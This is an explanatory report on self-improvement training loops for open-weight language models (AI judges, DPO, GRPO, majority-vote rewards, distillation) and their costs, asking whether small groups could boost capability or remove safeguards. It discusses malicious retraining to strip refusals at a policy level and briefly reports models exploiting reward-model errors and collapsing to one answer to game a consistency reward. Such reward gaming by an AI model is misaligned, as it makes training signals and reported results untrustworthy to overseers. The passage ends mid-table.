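# Can small groups strengthen open-weight AI models, or strip their safeguards, without human labelers?

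## What is a self-improvement loop, and where did human labelers come in?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets through training. A self-improvement loop continues that training without human scoring. The model writes answers to a set of tasks, software scores the answers, the model trains on the scores, and the cycle repeats. A few years ago, paid workers called labelers did the scoring. Other models and automatic checks now do much of it. Over the same years, companies have published the weights of many strong models for anyone to download and train further. An open question in AI policy is whether these two changes together let a small group make a published model more capable, or undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

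### Open weights

Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the trained model and run it, as Meta does with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Moonshot with Kimi. Open source means publishing the training data and code as well, as the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo, a family of models that Lambert helped build. Claude and the main GPT models are neither, since users reach them through the developer's servers and never hold the weights. The weights are enough for someone who wants to alter a model, because further training starts from them and needs only new examples.

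Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Kimi K3 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in August 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that advanced open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only several months.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. Safeguards are the trained refusals and other measures that aim to stop a model from helping with harm. Some licenses forbid certain uses, but Lambert points out that courts have not tested many of these terms. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore advises anyone assessing the worst case to look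 at what the model could do after malicious retraining. That assessment has to include how difficult the retraining would be, which depends partly on how much it costs.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. No small group can pay that, but it can download an open-weight model that has already been trained.

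Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably respond to requests. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, was asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, it produced three more writing assignments, which could plausibly follow such a request on a web page.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones people prefer more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive" and "highly labour-intensive", but notes that data written by models has begun to reduce the labor.

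### What the labelers did

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and announced in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published that March, describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. People did paid work at three points.

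The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, each with an example answer written by a labeler. Labelers did somewhat less writing than this figure suggests, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction. The answers were also often short. When labelers answered prompts written by labelers, half the answers were 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer.

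They also ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so there were several times more comparisons than prompts. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of one means that a labeler should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the reward model alone scored answers to 31,000 further prompts, for which the team collected no human labels.

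So even in 2022, a reward model served as a fair substitute for the labelers during the final stretch of training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers' rankings and tested them on other labelers' rankings, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But the reward model had to learn from people first, and only one person judged most comparisons because a second would have cost more.

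The third job was writing the tasks. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction, so labelers had to invent the first ones, and they wrote the great majority of the prompts in the supervised set. For some prompts, a labeler wrote an instruction along with several questions and their correct responses. Writing questions with correct responses was a minor part of InstructGPT but has become more important since. A computer can mark answers to a math problem with a known answer, or to a programming exercise with tests that the code must pass. This automatic check is called a verifier, and somebody has to supply the problem and the solution first.

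The labelers' work improved the model's answers. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and the reinforcement stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. Anyone reading those figures in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that human labor was the main constraint for a group that already had a base model.

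### The loop in four steps

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define self-improvement by two properties. The process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, and it repeats, with the output of one round feeding the next. "Self" is a loose word here. The definition allows outside help from a stronger teacher model, a verifier or a separate judge, provided that the loop runs automatically once somebody has set it up. The survey divides the work into more stages, including some that improve answers without changing the weights, but the part that alters a model comes down to four steps:

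1. **Generate.** The model writes one or more answers to each task.
2. **Score.** Something judges how good each answer is.
3. **Select.** A program keeps the answers worth learning from, or pairs good ones with bad ones.
4. **Train.** The weights change so that answers like the better ones become more likely.

Suppose a group has 1,000 math problems with an answer key. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a script checks the 8,000 results against the key. The group keeps the solutions that reached the right answer and trains the model on them. The retrained model then attempts the problems again and may solve some it failed before. The training algorithms vary considerably, but most fit this outline.

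Scoring is the step that used to need people. Generating and training take computing power, and selecting is simple once the scores exist. InstructGPT's training already worked much like this loop. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeat the process indefinitely by collecting new comparisons on the current best model and training a new reward model on them. But when people do the ranking, each repetition requires another round of paid work.

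Human rankings become less useful as a model changes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert explains that rankings work best when they compare answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and makes its own mistakes. Buying new rankings is slow. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, buyers may have to book math or coding specialists weeks ahead, and teams often discard a good share of the early batches. An automatic scorer removes both the delay and the labelers' wages, and the loop could hardly be repeated quickly without one.

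### The move to AI feedback

In December 2022, the AI company Anthropic published a method for training a model to be harmless with no human labels on harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with 16 short written principles. First, a model answered provocative prompts, criticized its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which took the place of the human rankings of harmlessness used in earlier work.

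Crowdworkers who compared the finished models rated the new ones as more harmless than models trained on human labels about harm. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Still, the result showed that a model's judgment could be good enough to train on.

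Constitutional AI still depended on people. Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts. The model that criticized and rewrote its own answers had learned to be helpful from human feedback. AI feedback replaced human judgment in one category, and the company had already paid for human judgments in the others.

In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data in this kind of training. The change came later outside the leading companies. Lambert says models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to write or judge training data, and the practice took off only with models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

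AI has also replaced human labelers unevenly. Lambert writes in the textbook that model-written data has largely replaced human-written example answers, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply in quantity. The evidence on rankings is mixed. Academic studies find that AI feedback performs comparably, but the leading companies still treat their human rankings as a competitive advantage. Tests and answer keys still need people. In 2022 this looked like the least important of the three jobs that InstructGPT's contractors did, but it has proved among the hardest to hand over to models.

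### Who counts as small

A small actor is a person or group that can spend up to about $100,000 and has no large computing cluster of its own. Because that covers very different people, it helps to consider three budgets: a hobbyist might spend $1,000 on rented chips, a determined individual or student group might have $10,000, and a young company or a research team with a modest grant might have $100,000.

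All three budgets are too small for the traditional market for human rankings. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, five times the largest of these budgets. Data vendors also favor large accounts and well-known names, so a newcomer may have to wait. Lambert adds that many new teams skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

### Two uses and one claim

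A small group might retrain a downloaded model to make it more capable, for instance at mathematics or programming, or to remove its safeguards. Both involve further training on the same weights, but there are reasons to expect the need for human labelers to differ.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, says that a model's capability limits the help it could give, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it will share. Removing safeguards changes only the model's willingness to help. Adding capability raises the limit, which sounds harder. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, supports that reading. It says post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but has limited power to teach new ones, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data that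 went into pre-training. If that still held, a small budget would change what a model is willing to do much more than what it can do. That may be less true now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

Refusals are also easier to score than proofs. Almost anyone can tell whether a model has refused to answer, but a group trying to improve a model's proofs needs a way to tell correct proofs from merely plausible ones, which can take an expert or a good verifier.

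Developers also added refusals separately from abilities, so it seems plausible that someone else could remove the refusals without removing the abilities. InstructGPT learned to be helpful before anyone trained it to refuse, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases it followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. Anthropic likewise started from a model trained only for helpfulness and added harmlessness afterwards.

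The claim at issue is that the price of human data limits what small groups can do to a released model. If so, cheap automatic scoring removes a barrier. Lambert comes closest to stating this claim, writing that model-written data cut the price of experiments, "opening the field to everyone who was priced out of human-data pipelines". Lambert is writing about research. Extending the point to misuse assumes that human data was what held people back, and that nothing equally expensive, such as computing, skilled staff or a trustworthy way of scoring answers, takes its place. The first assumption is doubtful because most open-weight models that people download have already been through post-training, so users get the benefit of any labeling the developer paid for at no charge.

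## How does a model train without human labels?

Without human labelers, a self-improvement loop needs another source of scores. Another model can judge the answers, a verifier can check them, or a program can take a vote among the model's own answers. A group can also train its model to copy a stronger one, which is called distillation. All of these methods depend on human work, but people did most of it earlier, often for another purpose.

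### A model as judge

Suppose a model writes two summaries of a news story about a town library that will open on Sundays starting in March. One summary gets the day and the month right. The other reads more smoothly but has the library closing on Sundays. A second model, the judge, reads the story and both summaries and picks the accurate one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A human labeler's comparison has the same form, so the same training methods work on both.

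*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested training without human labels on summaries and dialogue. An off-the-shelf model chose between answers, and training on its choices worked about as well as training on human ones. Training helped even when the model choosing was an exact copy of the model being trained, as it was before training. This is likely because choosing the better of two summaries is easier than writing a good one, so the answers a model picks can be better than the ones it writes on average.

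Model judges can also favor an answer because of its position or length. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to correct for both when it built 66,000 preference pairs for R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the judge compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The company averaged the verdicts, dropped pairs with close results, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the whole set.

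### What one pair does to the model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on preference pairs without the separate reward model that InstructGPT needed. In the older method, reinforcement learning pushes the model toward answers with high rewards while a penalty holds it near its starting point. For any given reward, a known formula describes the model that strikes the best balance between the two. Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. One term in it is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

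loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(W) / π₀(W)) − ln(π(L) / π₀(L)) ] )

W is the preferred answer and L is the rejected one. π(W) is the probability that the model in training assigns to W, given the prompt. π₀(W) is the probability assigned by the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The natural logarithm ln(π(W)/π₀(W)) measures how much training has changed the probability of W. It is positive if W has become more likely, negative if W has become less likely, and zero if nothing has changed. The terms for L are defined the same way. β controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference, with smaller values allowing more drift. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability, here the probability that W is the better answer.

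With β set to 0.1, both library summaries have log-ratios of zero before training, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. After some training, the accurate summary has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the faulty one has a log-ratio of −1, which makes it about 37% as likely. Multiplying the difference of 3 by β gives 0.3. The value of σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so the loss has fallen to about 0.55.

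Training keeps pushing the two summaries apart, though a little less hard than at the start. The worse the model orders the pair, the stronger the push. If the log-ratios were swapped, so that the faulty summary had +2, the loss would be about 0.85 instead of 0.55, and the push would be about a third stronger. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

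The judge's verdict affects the formula only by determining W and L. If the judge had preferred the smoother summary, the same formula would have trained the model to get the library's hours wrong.

### When the judge is also the student

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They started from base Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, some of good answers and some of good judging. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each out of five against written criteria such as relevance and clarity. Because the scores varied between attempts, the researchers had the model score every answer three times and averaged the results. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless they tied. The researchers trained the next version of the model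 on these pairs with the loss above, again with β at 0.1.

The researchers did this twice, with 3,964 pairs in one round and 6,942 in the next. Judging an answer is also a form of instruction-following, so the training could change how the model judges as well as how it writes. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's scores came to agree better with human rankings, so each round could begin with a somewhat better judge than the last. A separate reward model that stays frozen during training cannot improve this way.

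The training still depended on a good deal of human work. People wrote the 3,200 example answers in the starting set. The set also had 1,630 examples of judging, and although a model wrote the verdicts, the researchers kept only those that matched human rankings of the same answers. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already turned into an assistant. Yuan and colleagues note that the alignment data behind Llama 2 included more than a million annotations. They also show that the newly trained model can write the prompts itself, so the loop could run without Llama 2-Chat. But using any finished assistant as a judge still relies indirectly on the human rankings its developer collected.

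### Eight answers and an answer key

A verifier gives a plainer signal than a judge, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common way to train on such marks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm trains a second model alongside the first, typically of similar size, to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO saves the memory and computing that this takes. The model answers the same question several times, and the average mark of the group serves as the yardstick. Each answer then gets an advantage:

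A = (r − mean) / SD

Here r is the answer's mark, the mean is the average mark of all the answers to that question, and SD is the standard deviation of those marks, which measures their spread. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes drift from a reference model, much as β does above.

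Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 eight times and gets the correct answer, 408, three times. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero.

The basic version of the method applies one number to the whole answer. A solution that contains two mistakes but still reaches 408 gets the same +1.29 as one with no mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each step separately, but that requires a model that can evaluate the steps.

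The same mark can give an answer a different advantage in a different group. If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every mark would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round. A useful problem is therefore one that the model gets right only some of the time. Lambert notes that teams using GRPO often sample far more answers per prompt than they would with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

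### Who wrote the answer key?

DeepSeek used GRPO at scale for R1 and for an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. It earned a reward when a verifier marked its final answer or code correct, and an equal reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the expected places. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during long training runs.

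*DeepSeek-R1* lists extensive answer keys, covering 26,000 math questions from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, 17,000 programming problems, and 8,000 real software bugs with tests to check the repair. A program generated some of the logic problems, but people had written most of the other material, generally for students, contestants or other programmers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

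The websites that run programming contests do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had one of its older models write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then threw out any test that a correct submission failed, and from the rest it picked tests that caught known wrong submissions. It could only tell good tests from bad ones because it had programs already known to be right or wrong.

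R1 used more direct human labor than R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Annotators rewrote some of that reasoning in a more natural style, a model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results.

The text used in pre-training matters at least as much as the answer keys. GRPO can only raise or lower the probability of answers the model already produces, so the model must be able to write 408 before training can reward that answer. DeepSeek says its base model could produce plausible solutions for the training to select from because its pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning.

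### Agreement in place of an answer key

Some methods remove the answer key but leave the rest of the training process unchanged. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the questions they would be tested on, without the solutions. The model answers each question many times, a program finds the most common final answer, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward on larger sets of math problems. Both rely on the model's most common answer, which tends to be more accurate than a single attempt.

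This can work even when most of the answers are wrong. If the five wrong answers to 17 × 24 are all different, 408 wins the vote with three out of eight, and every answer gets the same advantage that an answer key would have given it.

Now suppose that the same eight answers include a shared mistake. In five of them the model adds 340 and 68, forgets to carry the one, and arrives at 308. The vote goes to 308:

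| Answer | Number of answers | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| 308 (wrong) | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

Every sign is now reversed, so training makes the mistake more likely and the right answer less likely, and 308 should win by more in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such an answer "false-popular" and describes how its share of the vote grows from round to round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, if training continues, the probability of whichever answer was most likely at the start approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification* proposes checking the popular answer with a tool. A calculator would settle 17 × 24, but a group with such a tool already has a verifier and hardly needs the vote.

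Taking more votes does not help either if the model favors the wrong answer. Suppose a question has two candidate answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority of nine votes is right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 99 votes only about 2%. If the model is right 60% of the time, those figures are 73% and 98%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates sampling error, which shrinks quickly as the number of votes grows, from error caused by a real preference for the wrong answer, which remains. Its method reduces the damage from sampling error by training more cautiously on questions with a close vote. But a wrong answer that wins decisively looks as reliable as a right one, and there is generally no way to tell them apart using only information from inside the training loop.

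### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority voting often works better than the example with eight answers suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each training update combines the signals from a batch of questions. In the models they measured, less than 1% of the change in how a model answered a question came from that question's own signal, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. One wrong vote therefore has very little effect, and many wrong votes do harm only if they push the model in the same direction.

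Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority votes with updates from real answer keys on five small models, and found that on average the two pointed in the same direction. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimated that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

They also corrupted the answer keys on purpose. When they reversed up to 30% of the marks at random, the update kept its direction but became weaker. In theory, 30% random errors leave it at 40% of its original size. When they reversed the same share by a fixed rule, marking down the longest right answers and marking up the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its direction.

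So it matters why the five answers were 308. If the model made a mistake specific to 17 × 24, the other questions in the batch will probably outweigh the error. If it tends to forget the carry in all its arithmetic, the errors add up and a larger batch will not remove them. This is why Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions. Their result also concerns one update at a time. Over a full run, training with real answers still ended with better results.

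Long runs can also teach a model to give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this would earn full marks from the vote, because the reward is for consistency. In some of their longer runs, the models ended up doing something close to this.

This method needs less human labor than a judge or an answer key, but it still needs some. Shafayat and colleagues used a set of 17,398 math problems, most of them from a website for competition training. They didn't use the solutions, but someone had already written clear questions that each have one short final answer, which voting requires. Two good summaries of the library story will rarely match word for word, so votes for them can't be counted in any simple way. Shafayat and colleagues also suggest keeping a small set of questions with known answers to show when training should stop.

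### Borrowing from a stronger model

In distillation, unlike the other methods, the useful information comes from outside the student, the model being trained. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways for a stronger model, the teacher, to supply it.

In the simplest method, the teacher answers each prompt and the student learns to imitate the answers. For 17 × 24, the teacher would write out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, and the student would train on all of that text. This can help when the student gets a problem wrong eight times out of eight. GRPO gets no signal from that group of answers, but the teacher's solution still contains steps to learn from.

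The teacher can also act as a judge, scoring answers that the student writes. The student then learns from its own attempts, including the bad ones. But the teacher has to process much more text, since 1,000 prompts with eight answers each give it 8,000 answers to score.

Kou and colleagues propose using the teacher only to write one answer per prompt. In the library example, it would write one good summary. The student writes eight of its own, scores each using the teacher's summary as a reference, and trains on the resulting ranking. This takes 1,000 requests to the teacher instead of 8,000. The student does not treat every low-scoring answer as wrong, since a summary can differ from the teacher's and still be good.

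Many distillation projects use only imitation, which can work at a large scale. While developing R1, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 training examples. Roughly 600,000 of them involved reasoning, and DeepSeek produced these by having one of its models attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct solutions. It then used such examples to train several smaller models to reason, and published those models too. Filtering out incorrect solutions matters because a student model that imitates a teacher model also learns the teacher's mistakes.

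A student model benefits from all the human work that went into its teacher. For R1, that includes the answer keys, the contest submissions, the annotators' rewriting and the pre-training text. Some distillation also happens by accident. DeepSeek says web pages in its pre-training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

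### Problems that the model writes for itself

Majority voting removes the need for labeled answers but still requires questions. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that writing good questions then becomes the bottleneck. Their system starts from a single prompt naming a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a problem. Another copy, the solver, attempts it several times, and both learn from the result.

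In arithmetic, the solver earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues considered having the proposer supply the solution too, but saw no reason to trust its answer over the solver's, because both are the same model. The proposer earns a reward when its problem is neither too easy nor too hard, meaning that some of the solver's answers agree and others do not. Over 20 steps of training, the proposer's problems went from 563 + 247 − 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111.

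The reward for difficulty cannot detect a shared mistake. If five of the eight answers to 17 × 24 are 308, the proposer would earn the full reward for choosing a good problem, while the solver would learn the wrong answer.

For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its code passes. Checking a program with tests is usually easier than writing it, which makes this reward more promising than a vote. But the model still writes the tests, and a wrong test would penalize correct code.

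*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces human labels with answers that a computer produces by running code. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and the system runs the program and records the output. For example, if the program returns the second-largest number in a list and the input is 4, 9, 2, 7, the output is 7. The system can then use "What does this program return for this input?" as a training question, with an answer that does not depend on the model's judgment. It discards programs that do not run, that fail a safety check, or that can give different outputs for the same input. This works well for code, where running a program gives the correct answer, but there is no equivalent test for whether a summary is fair.

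When a model writes its own tasks, the human contribution during this stage of training can be as small as one sentence naming a topic. But for arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues used a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. *Absolute Zero* starts from a pre-trained model, which can write a valid program only because it was trained on a great many programs, most of them written by people.

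## What does a loop cost in labels, computing and skilled staff?

A group that runs a self-improvement loop has to pay for scores, computing, and people who know how to set it up. Software has made the scores very cheap, at least for tasks that a model can judge. The other costs depend heavily on model size and task length.

### The price of a comparison

Studies of AI feedback usually give the human-labeled and machine-labeled models the same number of examples, which hides the main advantage of machine labels, their lower price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gave both the same budget instead.

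The researchers priced a human comparison at about $1.30. An earlier project had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or $1.30 to $1.55 each, and the researchers used the low end of that range. For the synthetic comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote conversations with two possible replies, and a model with 32 billion parameters picked the better one. Each synthetic comparison cost $0.0102 for helpful conversation and $0.0194 for summaries.

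Almost all of that money went on judging. Writing the conversations cost $15.56 in total, and judging them cost $1,052.67. For summaries, the figures were $12.64 and $2,111.78. Judging was expensive because the judge voted 32 times on every pair, with the replies in random order, and the majority vote set the label. A single vote agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on conversations and 88% on summaries, so a group that accepted somewhat noisier labels could cut the bill by more than 90%.

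Even with all 32 votes, $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic comparisons of conversations or 51,500 of summaries, but only about 769 human comparisons. At these prices, the 182,831 model-made comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost about $1,900, and the same number from humans about $238,000.

### What the labels bought

Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned each of three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimization. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of label, and for human labels they also tried $13,000, which buys 10,000 comparisons. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 new prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

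On helpful conversation, most of the benefit from synthetic labels came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, two of the models levelled off and the third, Olmo, got worse. Its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that models eventually stop learning anything new from one small model's examples. If so, spending more on the same labels would not help, but using a stronger model to write or judge them might.

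With $1,000 or less spent on human labels, even the best human dataset barely changed the models' performance. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summaries, human labels did not match synthetic ones for any of the three models. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human labels, against a peak of 72% with synthetic ones. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after $300 of human labels, and it took about $7,800 of them to get back to 42%. One plausible explanation is that a small set of examples disrupts an existing skill before there are enough of them to improve it.

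Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the two kinds of label, spending 95% to 99% of it on human labels. On average, the mixtures did no better than the better kind alone, and some did worse than either alone. This was a fairly crude way to combine them, so a few human labels on carefully chosen examples might help more.

The quality of the human data also varied widely. In one dataset, preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users reward jokes, and early comments get more attention, so a high score is a poor sign that an answer is helpful. Another dataset, labeled by annotators who followed written guidelines, gave much better results.

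There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact results. One AI judge labeled the synthetic data and another evaluated the finished models, so the second may have rewarded habits that the first had encouraged. Banerjee and colleagues checked the second judge against two of the study's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On conversations, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. The models were also small, and a small judge can assess helpfulness and summaries reasonably well. It would probably be much less useful for marking advanced mathematics.

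The dollar-matched budgets also leave out the cost of training. The study used about 9,650 hours on A40 chips, which are older and cheaper than the chips in leading data centers. If an A40 rents for 50 cents an hour, the training cost about $4,800, compared with roughly $3,200 for both synthetic datasets together. So computing may well have cost more than the synthetic labels, even though the models were small.

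### What published training bills include

An H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour, a price that *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses. Published costs for reinforcement learning on open models range from a few dollars to several hundred thousand.

The cheapest loops use very small models. In 2025, a team trained Tina, a family of reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that the best one cost $9 to train and test. All the experiments together cost $526, which is a better guide for a newcomer, who would not know in advance which settings work. The same year, the Agentica project trained DeepScaleR, also with 1.5 billion parameters, for about $4,500, using 3,800 GPU-hours on A100 chips. Both projects started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so these figures exclude the much larger cost of producing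 a reasoning model in the first place.

DeepSeek put the bill for R1 itself at $294,000, assuming each H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 went to the experimental R1-Zero, $82,000 to the final R1, and $10,000 to creating training examples. At the H100 price above, the same 147,000 chip-hours would cost about $370,000 to $440,000. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its bill is about three times the largest of the three budgets considered here.

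DeepSeek's figure excludes wages, the research that came before the final runs, and the base model, V3, which took another $5.6 million of chip time. The cost of building a model like R1 includes the cost of V3. A group can download V3 for free, but it still has to pay for its own staff and failed runs.

A more recent figure falls between these extremes. OpenRSI, a project that sets model-training tasks for AI agents, allows 20,864 H100-hours for one run of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, that is about $52,000 to $63,000. This benchmark budget gives a rough sense of scale, but does not show what a careful team would spend.

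Task length explains much of the spread, because a model has to finish an attempt before anything can score it. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows figures from a million attempts in one day of training at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 minutes for math and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering. If a group ran 1,000 tasks with eight attempts each, and each attempt took the median time, the math tasks would take about 930 hours of attempts and the software engineering tasks about 12,400. These are not chip-hours, since one chip can run many attempts at once, but the ratio helps explain why training on long tasks costs so much more.

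Scoring can also add to the computing bill. Lambert notes that recent training relies heavily on models as graders wherever no verifier exists. A group that uses a model instead of human labelers therefore spends part of what it saves on wages on renting chips. Model grading usually costs much less than human labeling, as the prices per comparison show, but long answers and large grader models raise the cost.

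Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", and compares it to pre-training at the start of 2023. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts post-training at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026. A small group can still copy the methods of 2022 or early 2025 on a small model, but the leading companies now devote far more resources to this stage, so the group may not be able to run the same kind of loop at the same size.

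### From 7 billion parameters to 700 billion

A model has to fit in memory to be trained, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual storage format. Ordinary full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter, the latest calculated change to it, and running averages of past changes. The table gives the minimum number of chips for models of three sizes, with rent at $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

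| Parameters | Weights alone | Memory for full training | H100s for full training | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB | 2 | $5–6 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 | $35–42 |
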